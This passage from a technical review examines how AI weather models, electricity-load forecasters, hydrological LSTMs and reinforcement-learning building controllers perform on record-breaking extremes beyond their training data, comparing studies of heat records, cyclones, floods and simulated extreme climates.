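Scoring a forecast only on days when a record occurred favours models that predict records too often, because their false alarms are not counted. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran other comparisons, including one limited to cases where both GraphCast and HRES forecast a record, and HRES still came out ahead. But a later paper that Zhang co-authored, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that the ranking depends heavily on the score. It covered 2022 and included Microsoft's Aurora. The table pools forecasts from one to ten days ahead. "Missed" is the share of actual records that the model did not forecast,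 and "false" is the share of its forecast records that did not happen.

| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false | Cold: missed | Cold: false | Wind: missed | Wind: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 49% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 65% | 22% | 90% | 36% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 70% | 37% | 91% | 68% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 94% | 43% | 96% | 76% |

HRES missed the fewest records of every type, but it forecast about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred. Aurora forecast fewer than half as many as occurred, but its heat-record forecasts were right much more often than those of HRES. A score that penalises false alarms more heavily than misses ranks the AI models above HRES at longer lead times. The better balance depends on the user. A missed freeze harms a grid operator far more than a false alarm does, so a grid operator would probably prefer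 HRES's errors. A dam operator who lowers a reservoir before every forecast flood loses stored water each time and might weigh misses and false alarms differently.

A forecast that is consistently too mild can still be informative, because a user who knows about the bias can correct for it. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) statistically adjusted each model's forecasts to fit the observed outcomes, then compared how much information they contained. GraphCast's forecasts were more informative than HRES's for every variable, type of record and lead time in 2020. Because the adjustment used the same year's outcomes, this result shows how useful the forecasts could be, not how well they would perform in operation. An operator would have to fit the adjustment on earlier years, and the method gives no probability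 to values beyond the largest outcome it was fitted to, which is a serious limitation for forecasting records.

Researchers also dispute what the soft cap means, because squared-error training by itself damps forecasts of extremes. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out that even an ideal forecast of the average could show a shortfall that grows with the margin by which an event breaks the record. Zhang's curves alone therefore cannot establish that the models fail because the weather is outside their training range.

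### Training without the strongest cyclones

An experiment by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, gives clearer evidence on this point, because it changed the training data and kept the model and its training method the same. Sun and colleagues trained Nvidia's FourCastNet on five versions of ERA5 for 1979–2015:

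- the full dataset
- a dataset without any moment when air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hPa somewhere in the tropics, which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data
- a control that lost a random quarter of the data but kept the strong cyclones
- two datasets that lost the strong cyclones of only one ocean basin, the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific.

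They trained five networks on each version, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The pressure of each cyclone fell below 970 hPa in ERA5.

The networks trained on the full data and the control data predicted fairly well how these storms strengthened, though the predicted storms were somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones, pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in a day in 2023, but every forecast from these networks had the storm weakening at first and recovering only slowly. When the forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken towards the range in that data. An emergency planner would have received a forecast of a moderate Category 3 storm, with nothing to indicate that it was wrong.

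These networks were as accurate as the others on cyclone tracks, weaker cyclones and ordinary global weather, so a developer who checked only the usual benchmarks would not have noticed the problem. The smaller dataset did not cause it, because the control used an equally small one.

Storms outside the tropics did not help the networks forecast strong tropical cyclones, although they often have pressures below 988 hPa and remained in the training data. These storms draw their energy from a different process, and their winds and pressure are related differently. Strong cyclones from another ocean did help. Networks trained without strong storms in one basin forecast strengthening for every Category 5 storm tested there, often to well below 970 hPa. In the Western Pacific, they did about as well as the fully trained networks on three of 13 storms. Even the fully trained networks violated the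 normal balance between wind and pressure within about 200 km of a storm's centre, so their success probably came from similar examples rather than from learning this physical rule.

FourCastNet is an early model. Sun and colleagues expect other models trained in the same way to behave similarly, but did not test this. If those models do, a record at one place may still be within a global model's training range. The Dubai rainfall of 2024 was roughly twice the regional maximum in the training data, yet GraphCast and ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that researchers attribute this to similar events elsewhere in the data. Many of Zhang's local records must also have similar events elsewhere. A load model fitted to a single grid has no examples from other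 regions unless its developers add them.

An event can also be unfamiliar without being unusually intense. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather forecast typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on the few storms that turned abruptly, such as Khanun in 2023.

### The heat wave and the winter storm of 2021

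Case studies of individual events give mixed results. In June 2021, a heat wave in the Pacific Northwest broke Canada's temperature record by 4.6 °C, reaching 49.6 °C. Pasche, Wider and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*, found that HRES had smaller errors across the region than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet up to 6.5 days ahead. In the more ordinary summer of 2022, the AI models did better than HRES at those lead times. In forecasts more than a week ahead, the AI models' errors during the heat wave reached at least three times their 2022 level, while HRES's errors reached about twice theirs. At the grid cells nearest Vancouver, Seattle and Portland, however, no model was clearly best, and HRES did worse than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather when temperatures fell after the peak.

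*Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026), a set of standard test cases, also covers this heat wave. AIFS was the only AI model to beat HRES on the highest temperature at every lead time. No AI model beat HRES on the event's low temperatures. Low temperatures matter for the grid because buildings cool less on hot nights, which leaves air conditioners with more to do the next day.

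The AI models did better on the winter storm of February 2021. At College Station, Texas, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had substantially smaller errors in wind chill than HRES. FourCastNet was the worst of the four, with errors that sometimes exceeded 40 °C at long lead times. Pasche and colleagues suggest that AI models may better detect subtle early signs of such a storm. Air that cold is also common further north, so the conditions may have been closer to the training data of a global model than to that of a model trained only on Texas. But all four models' forecasts for the coldest morning were too warm across the state. In McGovern and colleagues' broader set of freezes, the AI models also struggled to forecast the lowest temperatures at long lead times.

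None of the three AI models that Pasche and colleagues tested predicted surface humidity, which affects human health and how hard air conditioners have to work. For the humid heat wave in South Asia in April 2023, the researchers had to use humidity at a nearby pressure level instead, and the AI forecasts underestimated the danger over Bangladesh.

### Ensembles and newer models

The AI models in Zhang's test date from 2022 and 2023. Newer models produce an ensemble of dozens of possible outcomes, which users can turn into probabilities. Zhang and colleagues expected the newer models to have similar trouble with record-breaking events because they learn from the same ERA5 data. Tests on 2022 have mostly contradicted this, at least for heat.

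Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two of Google's models, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In forecasts of whether a heat record would occur three days later, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than ECMWF's ensemble and GenCast scored 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London exceeded every member of ECMWF's ensemble, even in the forecast made 12 hours ahead, while the AI models gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed.

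The AI models' lead was smaller when measured against readings from 5,778 weather stations. About half of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensemble forecasts, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's ensemble. Some of these misses are unavoidable because a grid cell represents an average over many kilometres, but a transformer or cooling tower has to operate at the temperature of its own location.

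Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, and measured how far each record exceeded the old one in standard deviations of local variability. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' scores for heat were 18–34% better than ECMWF's at the old record and 55–62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. Much of this improvement came from occasions when no record occurred, which helps explain why the result appears to contradict Zhang's. For WeatherNext 2, such occasions accounted for about 99% of the gain at the old record. Only 28 heat cases exceeded the old record by two standard deviations, and on those WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than ECMWF's. The overall scores are therefore a poor guide for an operator worried about missed heat waves.

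The results for cold are more reassuring. On the 203 cold cases beyond two standard deviations, WeatherNext 2's average error score was about half of ECMWF's. Results for wind were mixed, and one small AI model, GenCast-mini, did worse than ECMWF throughout. For tropical cyclones, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI ensembles on 178 storms. The two operational ones improved on ECMWF's ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than globally, but the storm intensities they predicted stayed close to those in ERA5, which tends to underestimate the intensity of strong cyclones.

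Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of reference data. Wessel and colleagues counted about 623,000 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 796,000 in ECMWF's operational analysis, but only 317,000 appeared in both. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated Zhang's comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, the three AI models forecast heat and cold records two days ahead more accurately than HRES if errors were measured against ERA5, but less accurately if they were measured against the operational analysis. HRES remained better at forecasting the strength of record winds with either reference. Zhang's finding is therefore better supported for wind than for temperature.

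The newer studies cover a single year, and ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution. Wessel and colleagues found that the AI ensembles were no worse than the physics-based one at forecasting record heat in 2022, but they say their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation. Sun's result still applies to events unlike anything in the training data from any region.

An ensemble forecast helps infrastructure operators only if their software can use the separate members. If an operator gives the load model only the members' average temperature, the forecast becomes too mild again on extreme days. Running the load model once for each member and scheduling plants for a high percentile of the results would preserve the warning, but the operator would also hold more reserve on days when the extreme weather doesn't arrive.

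### Proposed remedies

Zhang and colleagues propose adding simulated extremes to the training data, since physics-based climate models can generate many plausible events that nobody has observed. Sun's experiment indirectly supports this idea, because the same network could forecast Category 5 storms once its training data included strong cyclones. Those cyclones were reconstructions of real storms, however, and a network trained on simulated storms may also learn the climate model's errors.

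Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, created such events by making small changes to the starting conditions of real hurricanes. They turned Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, into a storm that followed a path like Sandy's in 2012 but had a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. They suggest using such storms as training data. A learned model can also generate extremes. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a rainfall generator whose developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods from training, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen still produced storms in the withheld range of duration and intensity. However, it was instructed to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecaster has to recognise from the weather that one is coming.

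Zhang's paper suggests using methods from extreme-value statistics, which deals with the tails of distributions, but reports no results for a global weather model. In a related change, developers have replaced squared error with training scores that reward an accurate range of outcomes. WeatherNext 2 uses such a score and did well on heat and cold records, but it also had more recent training data than competing models, so the score may not fully explain its performance.

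Hybrid models, which combine learned and physics-based parts, provide more direct evidence. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, the review of data-driven and numerical forecasts describes a regional physics-based model that took the weather at its boundaries from Pangu-Weather. It gave useful forecasts of areas with 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days when the boundary data came from the US global physics-based model. This is only one event, and a success at that lead time may be partly due to luck.

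Adding a standard statistical correction to ECMWF's ensemble, a much simpler combination, also helped with record heat. Wessel and colleagues fitted the correction using forecasts from 2018 and 2019, then applied it to 2022. The share of heat records hotter than every ensemble member fell from 39–45% to 9–16%, about the same as for the AI models. The corrected ensemble predicted heat records about 1.4 times as often as they occurred, and it still scored below the AI models on extremes overall. But an operator with an archive of past forecasts and local temperatures can fit such a correction without changing its weather model.

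## Tests of load and flood models outside their training range

Even a perfect weather forecast can lead to a poor forecast of electricity demand or river flow, because a second model has to convert the weather into demand or flow. Hydrologists have tested these second models much harder than power engineers have. In both fields, the models tested were learned forecasters that didn't control anything.

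### An ERCOT load model and its "extreme" hours

Abubakkar and colleagues, who used the fitted temperature-demand curve described earlier, trained their model on ERCOT's hourly load and readings from three Texas weather stations for 2018–2022. They tuned it on 2023 and tested it on 2024–2025. The model averages the predictions of two neural networks, one suited to short local patterns and one that relates hours further apart. Its average error was 1.18%, or 713 MW, compared with 1.41% for an earlier model by some of the same researchers.

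The training penalty for straying from the curve allows for ordinary scatter. If ŷ is the forecast, D(T) the load on the curve at temperature T, and ε(T) two standard deviations of the scatter around it, the penalty for each hour is

max(0, |ŷ − D(T)| − ε(T))²

A forecast inside the band incurs no penalty. On 142 events that the researchers flagged as extreme, the model's average error was 2.07%, compared with 2.61% and 3.48% for its two networks used separately. The curve penalty alone reduced the root-mean-square error on these events by 8.9%, and adding the penalty on large hourly jumps brought the reduction to 14.7%. In a cold snap on 22 December 2024, a version without penalties briefly overshot the actual load by about 3,100 MW.

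These gains are useful, but they don't show how the model would perform in unprecedented weather. The training data includes the February 2021 storm, so the researchers had already fitted the model to demand in a severe freeze. The test years did include an Arctic outbreak in January 2024 and a heat dome that summer.

The model also forecasts only one hour ahead, and its inputs include the load over the previous 24 hours. Once a freeze has begun, recent load already reflects the heaters that people have switched on. Load seldom changes by more than about 4,800 MW in an hour, so the latest reading alone rules out most large errors. A day-ahead forecast lacks such a recent reading. The researchers motivate their work with an operator who must decide on reserves 24 hours before a cold front, but a one-hour forecast can't inform that decision.

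The other difficulty is that "extreme" here means unusual for the month. The researchers flagged an hour if its load differed from the median of a one-month window by more than three times the typical deviation. A sudden warm spell in a mild November could qualify, while a record afternoon in a uniformly hot August might not. Dividing the average error in megawatts by the average percentage error gives a rough load of about 63,000 MW for the flagged events and 60,000 MW for the whole test period. The highest load in the dataset is 85,435 MW, so most of the flagged events were probably far below the system's peak.

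Two of the same researchers used a different definition in *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026). They defined an extreme period as at least three days in a row with temperatures above the 95th percentile or below the 5th. Such periods made up 6.2–9.8% of test hours on five grids, or three to five weeks a year. The February 2021 storm was about 8 °C colder than the cold threshold, so an average over all these periods is a poor guide to a storm like that one. Choosing test days by temperature does have an advantage over choosing them by high load, which makes even an ideal forecast look too low, for the reason given earlier about picking out extreme days afterwards.

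### Holding out extreme days

A stricter design keeps some extreme days out of training. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026) partly did this in *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change*. Their model bases each forecast on a sample of past days. The standard version of the method gives every past day equal weight, so a handful of relevant extreme days has little effect on the forecast when there are hundreds of ordinary ones. Their version scores each past day for its similarity to the day ahead and gives the most similar days more weight.

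The researchers tested the model on eight years of data from PJM and on a North American utility's data from 1985 to 1992, forecasting 24 hours at a time. They counted a day as extreme if the difference between its load curve and those of the surrounding two weeks was more than three standard deviations above the usual difference, and they set some of these days aside for testing. In the abstract, they report a 22% reduction in mean squared error relative to the strongest competing model, but their detailed results show a reduction of about 4% on the PJM data, which is smaller than the spread between runs, and 9% on the older data.

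The training data still included other extreme days, so the experiment shows how well a model can use a few similar cases, not how it behaves without any. This definition might also count a public holiday as extreme, because its load curve differs from those of the days around it, but miss a day in the third week of a heat wave.

None of these load studies uses a design equivalent to Sun and colleagues' cyclone experiment. An equivalent test would remove every day colder than some threshold from the training data, score day-ahead forecasts on those days, and include a control model trained with the same number of ordinary days removed instead. The 2021 storm in ERCOT's archive is an obvious candidate, although load shedding kept metered demand below what customers wanted.

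### What an average percentage error hides

Most load studies rank models by mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the error as a share of actual load. Yang, Tuo and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Weather and Time Features in Machine Learning-aided ERCOT Load Forecasting*, trained nearly 200 models on data from 2011–2021 to forecast the next four hours. The best model of each type had an average error between 1.26% and 1.68%, compared with 8.09% for repeating the latest load. Those years include the 2021 storm, but an average error doesn't show how well any of the models would have forecast load during the storm.

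A bad storm has little effect on the annual figure. Suppose two models run for a year, and both forecast too low during a three-day storm with a load of 70,000 MW.

| Model | Error in ordinary hours | Error in 72 storm hours | Average for the year | Shortfall in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2% | 10% | 1.27% | 7,000 MW |
| B | 1.3% | 4% | 1.32% | 2,800 MW |

A developer who chooses by annual average will pick model A, although its shortfall in the storm is two and a half times as large. Another weakness of the measure is that it treats forecasts that are too high and too low alike, as squared error does. It also divides by the actual load, so an error of 5,000 MW counts as 10% on a 50,000 MW day but only 6% on an 85,000 MW day, when the grid has less spare capacity.

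The same habit can affect which inputs a developer keeps. The best of Yang and colleagues' smaller recurrent networks used past load, hour, month and temperature, but not wind. In Abubakkar and colleagues' forecasts, however, wind speed was the seventh most influential input in normal operation and the fourth in the flagged events. Wind might therefore matter in a blizzard even if it looks redundant in an average year. The evidence is mixed, though, because Yang's larger networks did best with all the inputs.

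Some measures fit an operator's problem better, such as the largest under-forecast in the test period or the number of hours in which the shortfall exceeded the reserve. For models that forecast a range, researchers often use the pinball loss. When it scores a forecast of the 95th percentile, it weights each megawatt of load above the forecast 19 times as heavily as each megawatt below it. Hu and colleagues also report this loss, and by that measure their model improved on the next-best one by only 1.3% for PJM and 2.4% for the older data.

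### Floods withheld from training

Hydrologists have debated extrapolation for longer, and with better experiments. Many of their learned models are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a year of daily weather in order and carry an internal memory from one day to the next. Researchers usually train one network on hundreds of catchments (the areas that drain into each river), along with fixed descriptions of their soil, slope and climate.

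In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) tested the common worry that neural networks fail on floods larger than those in their training data. Using 498 US catchments, they trained the networks only on years whose highest flow had a return period of five years or less, then tested them on years with larger floods. They compared a standard LSTM with one that conserves water, the Sacramento model (a conventional model that treats the soil as a set of connected stores) and the US National Water Model. The LSTM's errors grew more slowly than the Sacramento model's as floods became rarer, and the researchers concluded that the worry was unfounded.

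They later found a mistake in their code, which had split the data at 10 January instead of 1 October, the start of the hydrological year. In the corrected results, published as *Corrigendum to "Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events"* (2023), both LSTMs still beat the Sacramento model on every measure, but the errors of all three grew at a similar rate. The National Water Model now did best on floods with return periods above 25 years. That comparison is unfair to the LSTMs, because the National Water Model's developers had calibrated it on 2009–2013, which overlaps with the test period, without excluding large floods. The corrected experiment therefore supports the weaker conclusion that the LSTM loses accuracy on unseen floods, but no faster than a conventional model with the same training data.

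Another limit of the design is that Frame and colleagues set the five-year threshold separately for each river but trained the network on all the rivers together. An ordinary flood in a wet, steep catchment can produce more flow per unit area than a 100-year flood in a dry one, so many of the withheld floods were probably within the range of flows in the training data from other rivers. Training data on strong cyclones from another ocean helped Sun's weather models in a similar way.

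### The ceiling on an LSTM's forecast

Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, instead kept all known floods in the training data, since no practical modeller would discard them, and then fed the network rainfall heavier than any on record. They trained a group of five LSTMs on 196 Swiss catchments. On 201 dates with heavy rain, spread over 25 catchments, they replaced the actual rainfall with the amounts that Swiss engineers expect once in 50, 100 or 300 years.

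Hydrologists often express river flow in millimetres a day, meaning the day's volume of water spread over the catchment. For a catchment of 100 km², 1 mm a day is about 1.2 cubic metres a second. The largest flow in the Swiss training data was 183 mm a day, from a flood in August 2005. The trained LSTMs could not forecast more than 73 mm a day on average, whatever the rainfall. The limit follows from the network's arithmetic:

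1. Each of the network's 64 memory cells holds a number c. Every day the network updates it as c(t) = f·c(t−1) + i·g. The "forget gate" f and "input gate" i lie between 0 and 1, and g, which depends on the day's weather and the previous day's output, lies between −1 and 1.
2. The cell's output is h = o·tanh(c), where the "output gate" o lies between 0 and 1. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so h stays within that range however large c becomes.
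3. The flow forecast is a weighted sum of the 64 outputs, ŷ = b + w₁h₁ + … + w₆₄h₆₄. The constant b and the weights w are fixed once training ends.
4. The forecast therefore can't exceed b + |w₁| + … + |w₆₄|, even if every cell is at its limit.

In practice, the forecasts peaked even lower, at 60 mm a day, and several consecutive days of 1,000 mm of rain did not raise that peak. This is partly because the cells respond slowly. Since i·g lies between −1 and 1, one day of rain can add less than 1 to a cell, so a cell that starts at zero can reach a tanh value of at most 0.76 on the first day. Baste and colleagues counted a cell as saturated at 0.9, and found that three-day storms saturated more cells than one-day storms. They also found that in most one-day storms the input gate kept the extreme rainfall out of the memory, or the forget gate discarded much of what the memory already held.

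As a result, the network's response to heavier rain flattens, although a real catchment's would be expected to steepen because saturated ground sheds a larger share of each additional millimetre. In the three catchments with the strongest response, rainfall rose by 39% between the 50-year and 300-year storms, but the LSTM's predicted peak flow rose by only 6%. A hybrid model, which combines an LSTM with a conventional hydrological model, predicted a 51% increase.

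Nothing in the architecture prevents training from producing larger weights and a higher ceiling. But only 66 days in the Swiss training data, about 0.01% of the total, had flows above 73 mm a day. Fitting them better might have cost accuracy on the other 99.99%. Squared-error training and noisy flood measurements may also contribute, and Baste and colleagues could not separate these causes. Larger networks and more varied data raised the ceiling without removing the problem:

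| Memory cells | Training catchments | Largest flow in training (mm/day) | Theoretical ceiling (mm/day) | Highest forecast (mm/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Swiss | 183 | 73 | 60 |
| 256 | Swiss | 183 | 120 | 76 |
| 64 | Swiss and US | 299 | 115 | 84 |
| 256 | Swiss and US | 299 | 193 | 110 |

Giving large errors more weight in training raised the smallest network's theoretical ceiling to 110 mm a day, but its highest forecast for the three most responsive catchments rose only from 60 to 63 mm a day. A newer LSTM variant whose input gate has no upper bound did worse than the original.

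These results are compatible with Frame's because the ceiling is a single number for the whole network, and in many catchments even a very rare flood stays well below it. Baste and colleagues found that the LSTM gave sensible predictions in catchments that produce little runoff, but fell behind the hybrid as forecasts approached the limit. On the actual rainfall for the 201 dates, the LSTM was slightly more accurate than the hybrid. An earlier study, *High Temporal Resolution Rainfall Runoff Modelling Using Long-Short-Term-Memory (LSTM) Networks* (2020), found that a suitably trained LSTM extrapolated well to Hurricane Harvey. The danger is concentrated in small, steep catchments with very intense one-day storms, where people have the least time to react.

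The artificial storms are an imperfect test. Baste and colleagues changed the rainfall but not the temperature or sunshine, and they applied rainfall statistics for single weather stations to whole catchments. There are also no measured floods to compare with a model's response, so the experiment can show that a response is implausible but not how large the error is.

### Rivers in a warmer climate

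Floods test a model's response to more rain. Reservoir planners, who need to know how much water a river will bring in 30 years, also need a model that responds correctly to gradual warming. If rainfall stays the same and the air warms, more water should evaporate and less should reach the river.

Wi and Steinschneider (2022), in *Assessing the Physical Realism of Deep Learning Hydrologic Model Projections*, trained an LSTM on 15 California watersheds, then raised temperatures by up to 4 °C and left rainfall unchanged. The network often predicted that annual flow would increase. A network trained on more than 500 US watersheds did so less often, which suggests that data from warmer places can partly substitute for data from a warmer future. Giving the network a conventional model's output as an additional input also helped, but not reliably.

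A model can predict the right direction of change but the wrong amount. In *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections* (2024), Wi and Steinschneider tested models of 212 watersheds around the Great Lakes under 4 °C of warming. They gave the models one of two estimates of potential evapotranspiration, the amount of water that the air could draw from a surface with an unlimited supply. One estimate depends on temperature alone and is known to exaggerate the effect of warming. The other accounts for the energy available from sunlight, and hydrologists consider it more realistic.

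With the energy-based evaporation estimate, three conventional models predicted a typical fall in average flow of 6–9%, much less than with the temperature-based one. The LSTM predicted a fall of about 20% with either, so it evidently relied on temperature and made little use of the evaporation estimate. The same LSTM had clearly outperformed the conventional models on past flows in rivers withheld from training, so that historical test did not reveal the problem.

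The national network, trained on 531 watersheds, did no better and predicted a fall of about 25% at sites in the region. Wi and Steinschneider traced the likely cause by comparing pairs of US watersheds with nearly equal rainfall. A watershed 4 °C warmer than the other in its pair had about 20% less flow, but it also received about 9% more sunlight. Warm places and warm days tend to be sunny, so the network could not separate the effects of temperature and sunlight. The experiment raised temperatures but kept sunlight the same, a combination that is scarce in the archive. Adding watersheds does not solve this if warmth and sunlight go together in nearly all of them.

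This test compares a model's projections with those of other models, because no observations of the future exist. Conventional models also disagree among themselves about low flows, so the test can show only whether a projection is plausible. It still gives planners good reason to distrust a standard LSTM's long-term projections, even if its forecasts for next week are excellent.

### Hybrid models and operational forecasts

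The hybrid that Baste and colleagues used avoids the ceiling by using the LSTM only to set the parameters of 16 copies of HBV, a simple model that treats a catchment as a series of leaking buckets. These copies then calculate the flow. The LSTM still saturates in extreme storms, but this only limits the parameters. More rain still puts more water in the buckets, so the forecast rises roughly in proportion. Real catchments may respond more steeply, so the hybrid could also underestimate a record flood. Its highest forecast, 144 mm a day, was below the largest flow in its training data.

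The advantage is small on real floods. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation*, repeated Frame's test in 531 US catchments, comparing a hybrid of the same design with an LSTM and a stand-alone HBV model. The LSTM was slightly better on floods with return periods of up to 25 years. For rarer floods, the errors of the hybrid and the LSTM differed less than the errors from repeated training runs of the same model. The hybrid did produce higher peaks, which suggests that it could respond more strongly to a flood larger than any in the test.

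Physical constraints can also reduce accuracy. In Frame's original analysis, the LSTM that conserved water did worse on unseen floods than the one that didn't. Baste's hybrid drifted further from the observed flow over time in four Swiss catchments, probably because its water budget did not match the measurements and its structure left no way to correct this. Rain gauges can miss some of the rain, and an unconstrained network can learn to compensate. For the Great Lakes, Wi and Steinschneider found that conserving water alone did not give a realistic response to warming. A version that also limited evaporation to the potential rate came much closer to the conventional models and remained competitive with the other networks on past flows.

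There is less evidence on this question from operational flood forecasting. Baste and colleagues cite a 2024 study led by Grey Nearing of Google Research as showing that LSTMs may have advantages over conventional models, particularly when trained on a global dataset. They also note that an LSTM can switch easily between time steps and between simulation and forecasting. These are good reasons for a flood agency to use an LSTM, but they do not establish what happens in a storm that pushes the forecast to the highest value the model can predict.

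An agency can calculate the network's theoretical ceiling before a storm, because it depends only on the trained weights. If the ceiling is lower than the flood a dam's spillway was designed for, the network can't predict that flood, however much rain is forecast. A duty officer who sees the river rising past the forecast may realise that something is wrong, but a controller with no other information about inflow would plan its releases for a smaller flood.

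## Simulator experiments with learned controllers under changed weather

Researchers test learned controllers mainly in simulators. They can score a forecaster against the record of a past heat wave, but that record can't show how a building or a river would have responded if a controller had acted differently. Simulators also let researchers create weather that has never occurred.

### How a building controller learns

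Reinforcement learning needs a state (what the controller can measure), a set of actions and a reward. Jang, Yan and colleagues (2024) used a typical set-up in *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*. They simulated a single-storey building of 464 m² hour by hour with EnergyPlus, a program that calculates how heat moves through a building and how much energy its equipment uses.

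- The state consists of 20 numbers. Five describe the weather outside, and the rest include the indoor temperature and humidity, the current setpoints, the number of people inside and the date.
- The action is a pair of setpoints, one for heating and one for cooling.
- The reward penalises energy use and discomfort.

With the researchers' settings, the reward for each hour is

reward = −0.00005 × P − 0.05 × D

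where P is the power draw in watts and D is the percentage of occupants whom a standard comfort formula predicts to be dissatisfied. D counts only if it exceeds 20% and there are people in the building. An hour at 5,000 W with 30% dissatisfied scores −1.75, while an hour at 12,000 W with 15% dissatisfied scores −0.6, so the controller learns to spend power on comfort. In an empty building only the first term applies, and the best score comes from switching everything off. The reward contains nothing about frozen pipes. That omission is harmless in most weather, but not in a hard freeze.

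The controller has two neural networks. One chooses the setpoints, and the other, called the critic, estimates the total reward still to come. After a stretch of simulated operation, the training algorithm makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic estimated, and less likely if it led to less. Jang and colleagues trained each controller for three million simulated hours, or about 342 years.

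The controller's training multiplied a reward by 0.8 for each hour of delay, so a reward 12 hours away counted for only 7% of its value. That is a short horizon for a building, whose walls and floors store heat for many hours. A controller trained this way gains almost nothing from cooling the building overnight before a very hot afternoon. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) describes the delay caused by stored heat as a continuing difficulty for learned control.

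### Training on weather that makes the controller uncertain

If the simulator always runs an ordinary year, the controller's training range is an ordinary year. The obvious remedy is to vary the weather at random, but many random combinations are unrealistic and use up training time. Jang and colleagues developed an alternative called ActivePLR, which looks for weather in which the critic is uncertain. It has five settings to adjust, which shift the average temperature, humidity, wind speed, wind direction and sunshine of a recorded year in Arizona. Before each simulated year, it takes these steps:

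1. It decides at random whether to reuse weather from earlier in the training or create new weather. Reuse becomes more likely as the store of past weather grows.
2. To create new weather, it runs the critic several times on the year's starting state, with a different random selection of the network's units switched off each time. If the answers vary widely, the critic is uncertain.
3. It calculates how this uncertainty depends on each of the five settings, moves them slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeats. Fixed limits rule out impossible values, and a penalty discourages weather far from normal.
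4. It trains the controller in the resulting weather for a year, then stores that weather with a score for how wrong the critic's estimates were. Weather with a high score, or weather that has not come up for a while, is more likely to return.

In step 3, the algorithm maximises

O(φ) = L(φ) − γ‖φ − φ₀‖

where φ stands for the five settings, φ₀ for their normal values, L for the variance of the critic's answers and γ for the strength of the penalty.

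Jang and colleagues tested the controllers in normal Arizona weather and in five hand-designed extreme climates: a hot drought, a wet and windy storm, a humid heat wave, a cold snap and erratic weather. None of the controllers had trained on these extremes. In normal weather, ActivePLR, a method meant to prepare controllers for extremes, earned a reward 9% better than that of an ordinary learned controller trained only on the normal year, and 24% better than that of a controller with fixed rules. It was clearly the best method in three of the five extremes and competitive in the other two. Over all six climates, it had 15% fewer days that broke the comfort standard than the ordinary learned controller, but its lead in reward was only 3%, so it seems to have helped most in normal weather.

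Training on random weather did more harm than good. In normal weather, the controller trained only on the normal year scored 8% higher than the one trained on random weather. In extreme weather, the controller trained on random weather did only about as well as the fixed rules. Jang and colleagues suggest that the random weather was too unrealistic for the controller to learn anything useful from it.

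The extreme climates are a limited test because each mostly shifts the averages for a whole year. The "cold snap" is a colder version of Arizona's climate rather than a sudden cold front lasting a few days, and the researchers didn't replay any record-breaking event. They also tested a simpler version of the method on 120 weather files from across the United States, and it beat ordinary training every time, by a median of 5%. But each file represents a typical year at its location, so it is unlikely to include record weather.

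Jang and colleagues expected a strong penalty in step 3 to improve performance in normal weather but worsen it in extreme weather. It improved performance in both, probably because it kept the training weather realistic. However, the penalty also steers training away from weather far outside past experience, which includes the most dangerous events.

### Relearning after conditions change

Another approach is to keep retraining the controller as new data arrive. Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020), in *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for control of Smart Buildings*, tested this on data from a three-storey building at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. Their controller set the temperature of the air leaving the central air handler and could change it by at most about 1 °C every half hour. They had no physics-based simulator of the building, so they trained neural networks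 on the building's records to predict energy use, then trained the controller against those networks.

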